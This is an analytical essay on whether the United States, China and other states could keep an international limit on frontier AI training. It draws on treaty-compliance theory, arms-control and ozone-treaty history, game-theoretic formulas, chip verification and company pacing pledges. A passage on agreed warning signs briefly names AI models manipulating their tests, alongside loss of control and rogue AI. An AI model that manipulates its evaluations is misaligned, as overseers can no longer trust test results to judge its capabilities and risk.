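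Cheating was common under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues treat as the most ambitious arms treaty of its time. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons each, above the 33,000-ton limit, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. Both countries had the means to comply, and a tonnage limit is a clear rule.

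The treaty on intermediate-range missiles in Europe and the first START treaty are harder to reconcile with the argument of Downs and colleagues, because both required large cuts but had no special provision for punishing violations. They suggest that these treaties may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet political system was coming to an end. This explanation is less convincing for the missile treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Downs and colleagues also admit that their argument fails if prisoner's dilemmas are much rarer in international regulation than game theorists assume.

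Chayes and Chayes partly answer this by arguing that a loose agreement can lead to more serious commitments. Governments did tighten the Montreal Protocol several times, but it also had trade penalties for outsiders, so the wish to stay in good standing was not the only pressure on them. Chayes and Chayes also argue that reporting and inspection deter cheating even without sanctions, because a state gains less from a violation that others are likely to discover. But, as Downs and colleagues point out, discovery matters mainly because of what the other parties do next.

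States would probably comply very well with a compute cap set above anything companies plan to train, but their compliance would show very little. A cap that stopped the next generation of models would be a deep treaty, and states' good record of keeping shallow treaties is weak evidence that they would keep a deep one.

### What happens to the idea of a breach?

Perez makes a different criticism. In ordinary treaty law, a serious breach by one party entitles the others to suspend or end the agreement. If the regime instead treats each violation as a problem to manage and adjusts the acceptable level of compliance, it becomes hard to tell when a party has broken the treaty and what the others may do about it.

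This criticism is partly unfair to Chayes and Chayes, whose article compares vague language and incapacity to the defences a lawyer offers in court. Such a defence can fail, so their account still allows for breaches. But the criticism matters for a limit between rivals. If the United States and China have given up training runs, each government needs to know when the other's violation frees it to resume them. If the answer depends on a long discussion of what is acceptable, either government might wait too long or leave the agreement over something trivial.

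Perez also argues that the managerial approach deals badly with conflicts over values. Some members of the whaling convention supported a ban to save enough whales to hunt later, while others had come to think that hunting whales was wrong. A review of performance could not settle that dispute. Better reporting likewise will not make governments want the same limit on AI if they disagree about whether it carries an existential risk at all.

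Perez's most serious charge against Chayes and Chayes is that their theory has no place for voters. They want international organisations to protect sympathetic domestic officials from the control of their own foreign ministries, so that the regime's work can continue. Perez calls such experts "new Platonic Guardians". This strengthens the objection about authority, because Kratsios and Rabkin fear just such an alliance of officials whom citizens cannot remove. Slaughter's account does better here, because it would give each country's courts or legislature the last word on what international law requires of its institutions.

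### Do rulers obey only when it pays?

Krasner is sceptical for another reason. He argues that rulers break even the norms of sovereignty when they gain enough by doing so. If they treat the rule against interfering in other countries this way, they will probably treat a new rule about training runs no better.

Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, replies that an actor may obey a rule from fear of punishment, from self-interest, or from a belief that the rule is legitimate. Hurd says scholars had neglected this last motive without good reason. If fear were the main motive, we would expect heavy spending on surveillance and poor compliance whenever the enforcer was not watching. Hurd argues that states largely take the norms of sovereignty for granted. Most governments, for example, never consider invading a weak neighbour, and so never work out whether they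 would benefit. Krasner could answer that most of them have little to gain from an invasion. Hurd accepts that nobody can observe an actor's motives directly to settle the matter.

Even if Hurd is right about old norms, a new AI treaty would not have had time to gain the same legitimacy. Krasner's view is also a problem for people who raise the sovereignty objection. If rulers set sovereignty aside when it suits them, a government that appeals to it against a limit may simply dislike the terms.

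### States that stayed out or left

According to Simmons, scholars of compliance have since shifted from debating schools of thought to testing specific mechanisms. One such mechanism is fear of losing standing, and the cases of three countries provide informal tests of it.

Chayes and Chayes cited North Korea as evidence that even a hermit state could not completely resist pressure from a regime. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but delayed the required inspection agreement until 1992. As Perez recounts, it gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two suspect sites, and suspended the notice hours before it took effect. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze its existing reactors. In exchange, the United States promised to arrange energy supplies in the meantime and new reactors that were less useful for making weapons, with a capacity of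 about 2,000 megawatts.

The arrangement collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 and has kept its arsenal through years of sanctions. If North Korea is one of the few isolated states to which the theory does not apply, then it was never good evidence for the theory, and its concessions in 1994 probably owed more to the promised reactors than to concern for its standing.

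India is a harder case because it was never isolated. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded to the test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India tested again in 1998, and the United States and several other countries imposed sanctions. Yet in September 2008 the group, at American urging, exempted India from its rule against supplying countries without full international inspections. India was not a member of the group and did not have to join the treaty or give up its weapons.

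In return, India put its civilian reactors under inspection, kept up its moratorium on tests and brought its export controls into line with the group's rules. It later applied to join the group, but China blocked it. Defenders of the theory can fairly say that India changed its behaviour to be accepted. But India obtained the main benefit of membership on much easier terms than the members had accepted, and its standing recovered, largely because the United States wanted a partner in Asia and exporters wanted a market.

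The United States has gone furthest in the other direction. In January 2025 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and in January 2026 from 66 more international bodies, including the UN's basic climate convention. Leaving a treaty with proper notice is not a breach, as Chayes and Chayes note, although it may weaken the regime. But if sovereignty consists in membership, the United States was giving up some of its sovereignty. The administration believed it was gaining sovereignty, and the immediate drawbacks of leaving did not change its mind.

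The withdrawal was also selective. The United States kept its permanent seat on the Security Council and stayed in the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Telecommunication Union. This supports the description, because even the most powerful state wants to be present where decisions affect it. But leaving so many bodies at once counts against the explanation, because a government that feared for its general standing would not have done so. The full harm to the United States may take years to appear, for instance when Washington needs votes or information from a body it has left.

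### When others cannot do without a state

Loss of standing threatens a state only if the other members are willing to treat it differently, and they lose something by doing so too. They lost little by excluding North Korea, but North Korea wanted little from the regime. Countries that wanted India's friendship eventually had too much to lose by excluding it. A country that refused to deal with the United States over an AI treaty could lose access to American chips, models, markets and military protection. Few governments would accept that to punish a violation of a compute cap, and many would find it similarly hard to shun China, on which they depend for manufactured goods.

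The theory should apply better to other countries with advanced AI industries. Britain or South Korea, for example, could lose a great deal if the two largest powers stopped treating it as a reliable partner. For these states, good standing in a regime that Washington and Beijing both supported would be worth giving up considerable freedom of action.

General reputation only weakly restrains the United States and China, because each already distrusts the other and neither depends on third countries' approval. Each might be deterred by the more specific threat that, if it breaks the limit, the other will resume the training it had given up.

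## How do conditional commitments work?

A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only while named others keep the same promise. For example, a government might threaten to resume training if its rival does. Defenders of a common limit propose such commitments to governments that fear holding back alone. This reply requires less goodwill than the membership reply, because it can work between two states even if neither cares what the other thinks of it.

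### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

States have no common government to enforce their bargains. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in International Relations*, infers that whatever makes them cooperate "must be consistent with the principles of sovereignty and self-help". Reciprocity meets this condition because each state enforces the bargain itself, by treating the other as the other treats it.

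Keohane distinguishes two meanings of reciprocity in an abstract for the journal International Organization (1986). Specific reciprocity is an exchange of things of equal value between named partners. In diffuse reciprocity, the partner is a group, nobody keeps exact accounts, and members follow general rules because they expect the group to keep following them.

American tariff policy has used both kinds of reciprocity. Before 1923, if the United States cut a tariff for France in return for a concession, another trading partner could usually claim the same cut only by offering something equivalent. This prevented free riding, but every cut led to new haggling over what counted as equivalent. After 1923, the United States extended such cuts automatically to its treaty partners and expected the same from them. This avoided the haggling but let some countries benefit without giving much. Keohane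 thinks neither kind of reciprocity is perfect.

The membership reply relies on diffuse reciprocity. Specific reciprocity suits the United States and China better, and it answers the rivalry form of the sovereignty objection because the limit binds each state only if it also binds the other. It partly answers the authority form too, because each government decides for itself whether the other has complied, a decision Rabkin did not want to hand to an outside body. Specific reciprocity offers nothing to a government that simply wants to keep its freedom of action, because both states give up some of that freedom while the deal lasts.

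It is hard to establish that two countries' AI commitments have equal value. Under the same compute cap, the United States would probably give up more training runs than the other country because it has a larger share of supercomputers. A government that judges compliance itself may also excuse its own lapses as accidents and treat its rival's as cheating.

### When does the threat keep both sides honest?

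In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by defecting whatever its rival does. If the game continues, it also has to consider what its rival will do next. Suppose both states restrain themselves until one defects, and both defect in every round after that. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state puts on the next round compared with the present one.

A state that keeps the deal gets R in every period, which is worth R + *d*R + *d*²R + …, or R/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Keeping the deal is at least as good if

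R/(1 − *d*) ≥ T + *d*P/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives

*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the earlier payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A state that cares at least half as much about next year as about this year will therefore keep the deal, provided that it expects its rival to keep it too. (If each expects the other to cheat, both will cheat at any value of *d*. The threat can sustain restraint but cannot start it.)

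The weight *d* reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next period. A government might value next year at 95% of this year but think there is an even chance that somebody will have won the AI race by then. Its *d* is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, which is too low for the threat to work. Some people in the industry think AI could advance that fast. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote in July 2026 that many experts thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was plausible within two years.

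A known end date causes a similar problem. In the last period neither state has anything to lose by cheating, so both cheat. That removes the reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Keohane notes that this result depends on perfect information, and that even a little uncertainty about the other state can make reciprocity rational again.

The calculation also assumes that the victim sees the cheating after one period. If it goes unseen for *n* periods, the cheater collects T for all of them before its payoff falls to P, and the condition becomes

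*d*ⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If *n* is 4, *d* must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84.

A longer delay can be overcome by enough patience, but a lasting lead may not be. The formula assumes that once the victim finds out and resumes training, both states are back where they would have been if neither had ever held back. Suppose instead that the cheater has gained an advantage the victim can't reverse, so that its payoff after discovery is L, which is higher than P. Replacing P with L in the formula gives these minimum values of *d*:

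| Periods before discovery | No lasting lead (L = 1) | Some lasting lead (L = 2) | Lead as good as the deal (L = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No value below 1 is enough |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | No value below 1 is enough |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | No value below 1 is enough |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 | No value below 1 is enough |

In the last column, the cheater does better while hiding than it would have under the deal, and no worse afterwards, so the other parties don't punish it by resuming training.

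It is unclear which column describes frontier AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which suggests that followers can match a given model fairly soon. But a state that trains a model in secret could use it to help build the next one, and its lead might then grow. A lower cap would reduce this danger, but each state would have to give up more.

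If punishment is permanent, one false alarm ends the deal. With a 5% chance each year that one state wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the deal will last about 20 years on average, even if neither ever cheats. A temporary suspension would let the deal survive such mistakes, but it would deter cheating less.

### How soon would a violation come to light?

How conditional commitments work depends mostly on chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways for governments to check on each other's AI work, assuming that well-resourced states would try to deceive inspectors. They would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to find and several sites can train one model together, whereas the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow.

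Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. A less intrusive method would work out each chip's rough location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. However, the chip would identify itself with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could re-run samples to check it, but they would need computers that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, but it couldn't exchange data quickly enough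 to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Another option is to attach a tamper-proof processor to each chip to record or restrict the chip's work. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

The survey concludes that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, if they had the political will and physical access. But the vast majority of the methods it covers still need years of research. Inspection also gets harder as dangerous runs need less compute, and as better distributed training lets a state spread a forbidden run over many smaller sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips.

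In the formula, *n* could be quite small for a violation at a declared site, where inspectors are present or visit often, but much larger for a programme that uses smuggled chips. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to help detect such programmes, since they can expose many kinds of violation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make verification a key part of their design for a compute limit led by the United States and China because the parties do not trust each other. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Because the tools will take a long time to build, starting early makes sense even for a government that is undecided about a limit.

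### Writing the condition into a treaty

A treaty can make a promise conditional at the start, through its rule on entry into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when it has been ratified by 44 listed states, which had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. The list ensured that no nuclear power would give up testing while another listed state stayed free to test, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. The treaty has never entered into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed it, while China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

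India had objected to the list on grounds of sovereignty, because making the treaty depend on India's joining put pressure on India to join. India saw the list as an attack on its freedom to refuse, although the list protected that freedom for some other states.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an easier condition. It needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states, and it took effect in March 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992. A short list of required states lets a treaty start sooner but leaves more states outside. An AI limit could perhaps require only two. Dean Ball of OpenAI, in a comment that thezvi quotes, thought the United States and China were enough to begin with. Requiring both would give each a veto, but a limit that one of them had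 not joined would be worth little to the other.

An entry-into-force rule does not help a state whose rival joins and then cheats. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties, covers that case. China is a party to the convention, and the United States has not ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, Article 60 allows the other to suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. A material breach means repudiating the treaty without justification or violating a provision essential to its purpose.

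When one party breaches a treaty that has many parties, a state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, any of them may suspend its own obligations towards all the others. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. A limit on AI would probably qualify too, because a state has only one AI programme and can't race against a violator while holding back towards everyone else.

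Article 60 is therefore close to a legal form of specific reciprocity, but it does not determine who has broken the treaty. When Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, it alleged that the United States was not complying. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and the treaty has since expired.

Governments can also be slow to act on what they know. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not suspend the treaty until 2019. For a would-be cheater, *n* includes the years the victim spends arguing about the evidence. With the standard payoffs, a five-year delay raises the required *d* from 0.5 to 0.87.

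Many arms treaties also allow a state to leave when nobody has cheated. START, the 1991 American–Soviet nuclear arms treaty, let a party withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, without relying on a Russian violation. Finke recounts that President George W. Bush argued the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks".

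A supreme-interests clause protects sovereignty better than Article 60 does, because it lets a government leave over a danger from a third country, or because it has changed its mind about what its interests are. As a result, its rival gets less in return for its own restraint. The notice period limits the damage by giving the rival time to respond, but it offers less protection than it seems to under a cap on training, because such a cap does not by itself stop a state from buying chips. A state could lawfully build up a large stock, give notice, and start a huge training run on the day its obligation ended. Limiting chips or monitoring them closely would make this harder.

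A treaty without a withdrawal clause may not bind its parties forever. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties can end it by common consent, and a state may be able to leave if the parties meant to allow that. A state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. Finke thinks one likely case would be a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. Agreeing on exit terms in advance is probably better than arguing about them during such a crisis.

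### When would the limit end?

Exit clauses let a dissatisfied state leave a treaty. States also need to know when a limit has achieved its purpose, but other treaties offer little guidance on this. In a paper for a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty.

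The paper assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute, and that a few weaker AI powers have stayed out. The parties would raise the cap in steps, each time a stated condition was met. A high enough cap would amount to no limit. Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how well they preserve sovereignty, how easily the parties can verify them, and whether they have a precedent, in that order of importance.

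These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date, for example, is easy to verify, but the danger may not have passed by then. A council of experts could estimate the danger more accurately, but a government might disagree with the council about how much risk to accept, and would then see the council's rulings as a loss of sovereignty. A count of AI accidents is simple to apply, but a good record with weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause accidents on purpose.

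Finke proposes putting the cap in place first and settling the conditions later. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and would take effect only if the parties accepted them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. In the meantime, a party could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

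The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. An outsider that acquired enough chips to match the leading members would still need somewhere to house them, and the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months. A member that gave notice when building began could resume training before the outsider caught up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

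This is a sensible start for governments that agree there is a danger but not on what would remove it, and it leaves the important decisions with them. But the five-year term gives both sides a date to prepare for, and Finke admits that developers who expected the treaty to lapse could use its last years to prepare for a sprint afterward. A party that wanted to resume training could also refuse every proposed condition and then refuse an extension.

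The paper is weaker on why the parties would comply. It assumes that they cannot switch off each other's chips, and concludes that they would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. Concern for reputation is a weak restraint on the United States and China.

### What companies have promised

Much of the recent talk of conditional restraint has come from companies and their staff. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people eventually signed. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

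The statement describes the problem that conditional commitments are meant to solve, but contains no promise to slow down on any condition. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that it "does not ask any company to slow down at the moment". Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. The endorsements are good evidence that the companies want the option of a joint slowdown, but much weaker evidence of what any of them would give up for it.

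In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and proposed three steps (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Most of the slowing down would thus be done jointly, not by Anthropic alone.

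In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a more capable model to improve later models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reported in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

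These voluntary measures would postpone dangerous capabilities very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay postpones them by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's research continues during the delay.

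The waiting periods have somewhat more effect in the group's model. If companies kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but this is not independent confirmation because they come from one model. Both fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

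Unsurprisingly, a company offers little on its own. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma loses if it alone shows restraint, and Amodei still holds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But Lifland notes that the experiment may help others learn how to run a waiting period.

A company's pledge also differs in kind from a state's obligation. Anthropic can change its policy without breaking a treaty, so China would have no breach to invoke if it did. Anthropic also cannot bind OpenAI or a company founded next year, whereas a government that accepts a limit has to impose it on every developer in its territory. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. Officials in Beijing could raise the same doubt about the motives behind any American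 proposal.

Lifland describes something closer to a conditional commitment between states. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Because one side would move first, this could start cooperation, which a threat can't do. But the United States would have to restrain itself alone for a while, which conditional commitments are supposed to avoid. With a lead of about seven months, it could not wait very long for an answer.

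### Agreeing on when to brake

A government may be more willing to accept a limit that does not apply yet. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on which steps in AI development to slow or pause if they appear. The signs could include a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual rise in computing power. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, does not expect the two governments to agree on surveillance or military AI. They would only need to agree that neither benefits from losing control of AI systems or from a biological catastrophe.

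The proposal leaves both states more freedom of action than a permanent cap, since neither gives anything up until the danger is near. Verification would be harder, because inspectors can count chips, but it is mainly the company that knows how much of its research AI does or how a model behaves in tests. A state whose laboratory triggered the commitment would also have a strong reason to keep quiet about it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance is the rational choice.

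The brakes would also be needed when the temptation to cheat was greatest. Suppose that when the signs appear, a decisive capability is so close that the payoff for racing on alone, T, has risen from 5 to 11, while R and P are still 3 and 1. The required *d* then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But the same signs might convince both governments that racing on together would be a disaster. If that lowered P from 1 to −9, the required *d* would fall to 0.4. Whether the brakes held would depend on how each government read the signs, so the two would need to look at the same evidence well before the brakes were needed.

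## How do trade measures bring outsiders into a treaty?

If the United States and China agreed to restrain each other, other countries could stay out. An outsider would benefit from the lower risk without accepting the limits, and it could attract the companies, researchers and data centres that the two had restricted. In the earlier example, where a cap cut State A's yearly risk from about 4% to 1%, a third country with an uncapped laboratory as dangerous as State B's old programme would bring the risk back to about 4%.

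Economists call the first problem free-riding and the second leakage. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, finds both in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The United States stayed out, partly because it feared that carbon-heavy industries would move to countries without limits. Its absence gave Canada and Japan the same worry about American competitors. They ratified only after winning a generous allowance for the carbon their forests absorb, which weakened the limit for the countries that stayed.

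Conditional promises have not solved this problem among large groups of countries. In 2007, the European Union offered to cut its emissions by 30% instead of 20% if other rich countries did the same. Barrett points out that the EU had made two similar offers in the 1990s and that the others had rejected both.

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist Nordhaus (2015) helps to explain why by distinguishing internal penalties, which use only the payoffs of the game itself, from external ones, which draw on something else the players value. The threat to resume training is an internal penalty, and such penalties are weak in a large group. Suppose that countries are identical, each country's cost rises with the square of its own cuts, every cut benefits all countries equally, and treaty members choose the cuts that are jointly best for them. In suitable units, a country acting alone cuts by 1 at a cost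 of ½. Each of *m* members cuts by *m* at a cost of *m*²/2 and gains *m*² from the group's cuts, leaving it with *m*²/2. If one member leaves, the others each reduce their cuts to *m* − 1, which still gives it (*m* − 1)², and its own cut of 1 adds a net ½.

In a treaty of two, a member gets 2 by staying and 1.5 by leaving. With three members, a member gets 4.5 either way, and with four it gets 8 by staying and 9.5 by leaving. No treaty with more than three members holds together, however many countries there are. A larger treaty needs an external penalty, usually a trade measure.

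### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 4 governs trade with countries that have not joined.

From 1 January 1990, the article required every party to ban imports of the original controlled substances from non-parties. A chemical company therefore could not move its CFC plant to a non-party country and ship the product back.

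The treaty also restricts exports to outsiders. In the 1987 version, which UNEP's *Article 4* reproduces, only developing-country parties had to stop exporting the substances to outsiders from 1993. Richer parties could continue, but under another article these exports would count towards their own consumption limits. The amended text, also published by UNEP, requires every party to ban these exports. An outsider that made no CFCs would then have nowhere to buy them.

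The parties also had to list products that contain the substances, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and ban imports of these from non-parties. A party could escape this duty by objecting to the list. The ban threatened countries that exported no CFCs but sold many appliances.

Finally, the parties had to consider banning goods made with the substances but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, according to UNEP's *Decision V/17*. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a circuit board looks the same whatever solvent the factory used.

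Under Article 4, parties must also discourage exports of the technology for making the substances, and may not provide new subsidies, credits or insurance for such exports. Equipment for recycling the substances or developing alternatives is exempt.

A country can avoid the trade bans without joining. Under paragraph 8, the parties may allow trade with a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to show it. They did this for Colombia in 1992, while it was still completing its membership (UNEP's *Decision IV/17B*). A government that refuses on principle to bind its successors can therefore keep its trade by following the controls without joining. It still has to accept other countries' judgement of its data, so the exemption only partly meets the sovereignty objection about authority.

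Paragraph 9 helps the parties tighten the treaty by treating a state as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. A member can refuse a new amendment, as sovereignty requires, but it then faces the trade bans on the substances the amendment covers.

### Chemical weapons and hazardous waste

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets stricter trade limits for more dangerous chemicals. Parties may transfer the most dangerous listed chemicals, which include nerve agents, only to other parties and only for a few purposes, such as medical research. Since 2000, the convention has also banned trade with non-parties in a second group of chemicals. Parties may export a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, to a non-party if its government certifies that the chemicals will not go into weapons. An AI treaty could copy this by banning sales of the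 best chips to outsiders and asking for assurances about ordinary ones.

The Basel Convention of 1989 bans trade in hazardous waste between parties and non-parties, but it allows separate agreements with outsiders that protect the environment equally well. The United States never ratified the convention and still trades waste with other rich countries under such an agreement. This kind of exemption helps a large outsider with willing partners more than a small one, and it removes much of the pressure to join. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* suggests that negotiators of a future plastics treaty consider a complete ban on imports of plastics and their ingredients from non-parties.

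### The tipping point

Barrett argues that trade bans can produce full membership by creating a tipping point. A country loses more by staying out as more of its trading partners join. Once this loss exceeds the net cost of complying, the country is better off joining, and its joining increases the loss for those still outside.

In a simple example, ten identical countries each earn $5 billion a year from trade with each of the others. Complying with the treaty costs a country $15 billion a year more than it gains from its own restraint. Members may not trade with non-members, so a country that joins also loses its trade with every country still outside.

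| Other countries already in | Yearly loss if it stays out | Yearly loss if it joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $60 billion |
| 3 | $15 billion | $45 billion |
| 6 | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 7 | $35 billion | $25 billion |
| 9 | $45 billion | $15 billion |

If fewer than six other countries are in the treaty, a country does better to stay out, and any members would want to leave. If more than six are in, it does better to join. Under the same trade ban, the treaty therefore tends to end up with either no members or all ten countries.

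If a treaty restricts trade with non-members, the first states to join could cut themselves off from most of their trading partners. This is a reason to delay the treaty from taking effect until it has enough members. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled, so a government could ratify without that risk.

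A threat of trade measures doesn't have to be carried out if it works, and Barrett gives an example from within the WTO. The United States put tariffs on steel in 2002 and lost the resulting case, and the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

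### Climate clubs and the European carbon levy

Nordhaus modelled a similar threat for climate policy. Each member of a "climate club" would keep its domestic price of carbon dioxide above an agreed minimum, such as $25 a ton, by any method it chose. Members would put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution making the goods had caused.

Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions in the model hardly reduced emissions. Nordhaus tried tariffs of up to 10% and found that a fairly low one would bring in most countries as long as the carbon price was no more than $50 a ton. IIASA's *A new model for climate treaties* (2014), a report on a lecture in which Nordhaus presented earlier results, says that a majority of world regions would join at $25 or $50 a ton. At $75 to $100, participation would be at best about half as high.

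Participation falls as a treaty gets stricter because the cost of membership rises while the penalty for staying out remains the same. In the simplest version of the model, doubling the carbon price doubles the cut in emissions and quadruples its cost. A trade measure that brings countries into a mild treaty may therefore fail to bring them into a strict one. This is consistent with Downs and colleagues' finding that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. A tariff might persuade a country to accept a compute cap well above what its current training runs use, but not one that would close its main laboratory.

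The EU's carbon border levy is a more limited measure. Barrett distinguishes trade restrictions that neutralise leakage from those that punish a country for not joining. The levy mainly does the first, because its rate depends on the emissions released in making an imported good, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. But Bourany (2024) notes that it could also give trading partners a reason to adopt climate policies, since their exports would then face a smaller charge.

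Importers have owed the levy since January 2026 on steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, but they only start buying the certificates to pay it in February 2027. It is therefore too early to judge how the levy affects trade. There are some signs that the prospect of it encouraged carbon markets abroad. Turkey passed a law in July 2025 to set up a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. But both had long been planning carbon markets, so it is hard to say how much the levy contributed.

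The levy also shows how hard it is to charge for how a product was made. Barrett observed that two identical products from the same country can have very different emissions, depending, for instance, on how the electricity used to make them was generated. The EU lets importers use standard estimates when they lack good data, which makes the levy workable but less accurate. Nordhaus's uniform tariff avoids the problem because customs officers need to know only a product's country of origin.

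### Did trade threats make the Montreal Protocol universal?

The Montreal Protocol began with 46 ratifications, and by 2009 every country had ratified it. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* emphasises that the first group included all the major producers, including the United States, France, Germany and Japan. It lists smooth trade and financial aid as benefits of membership.

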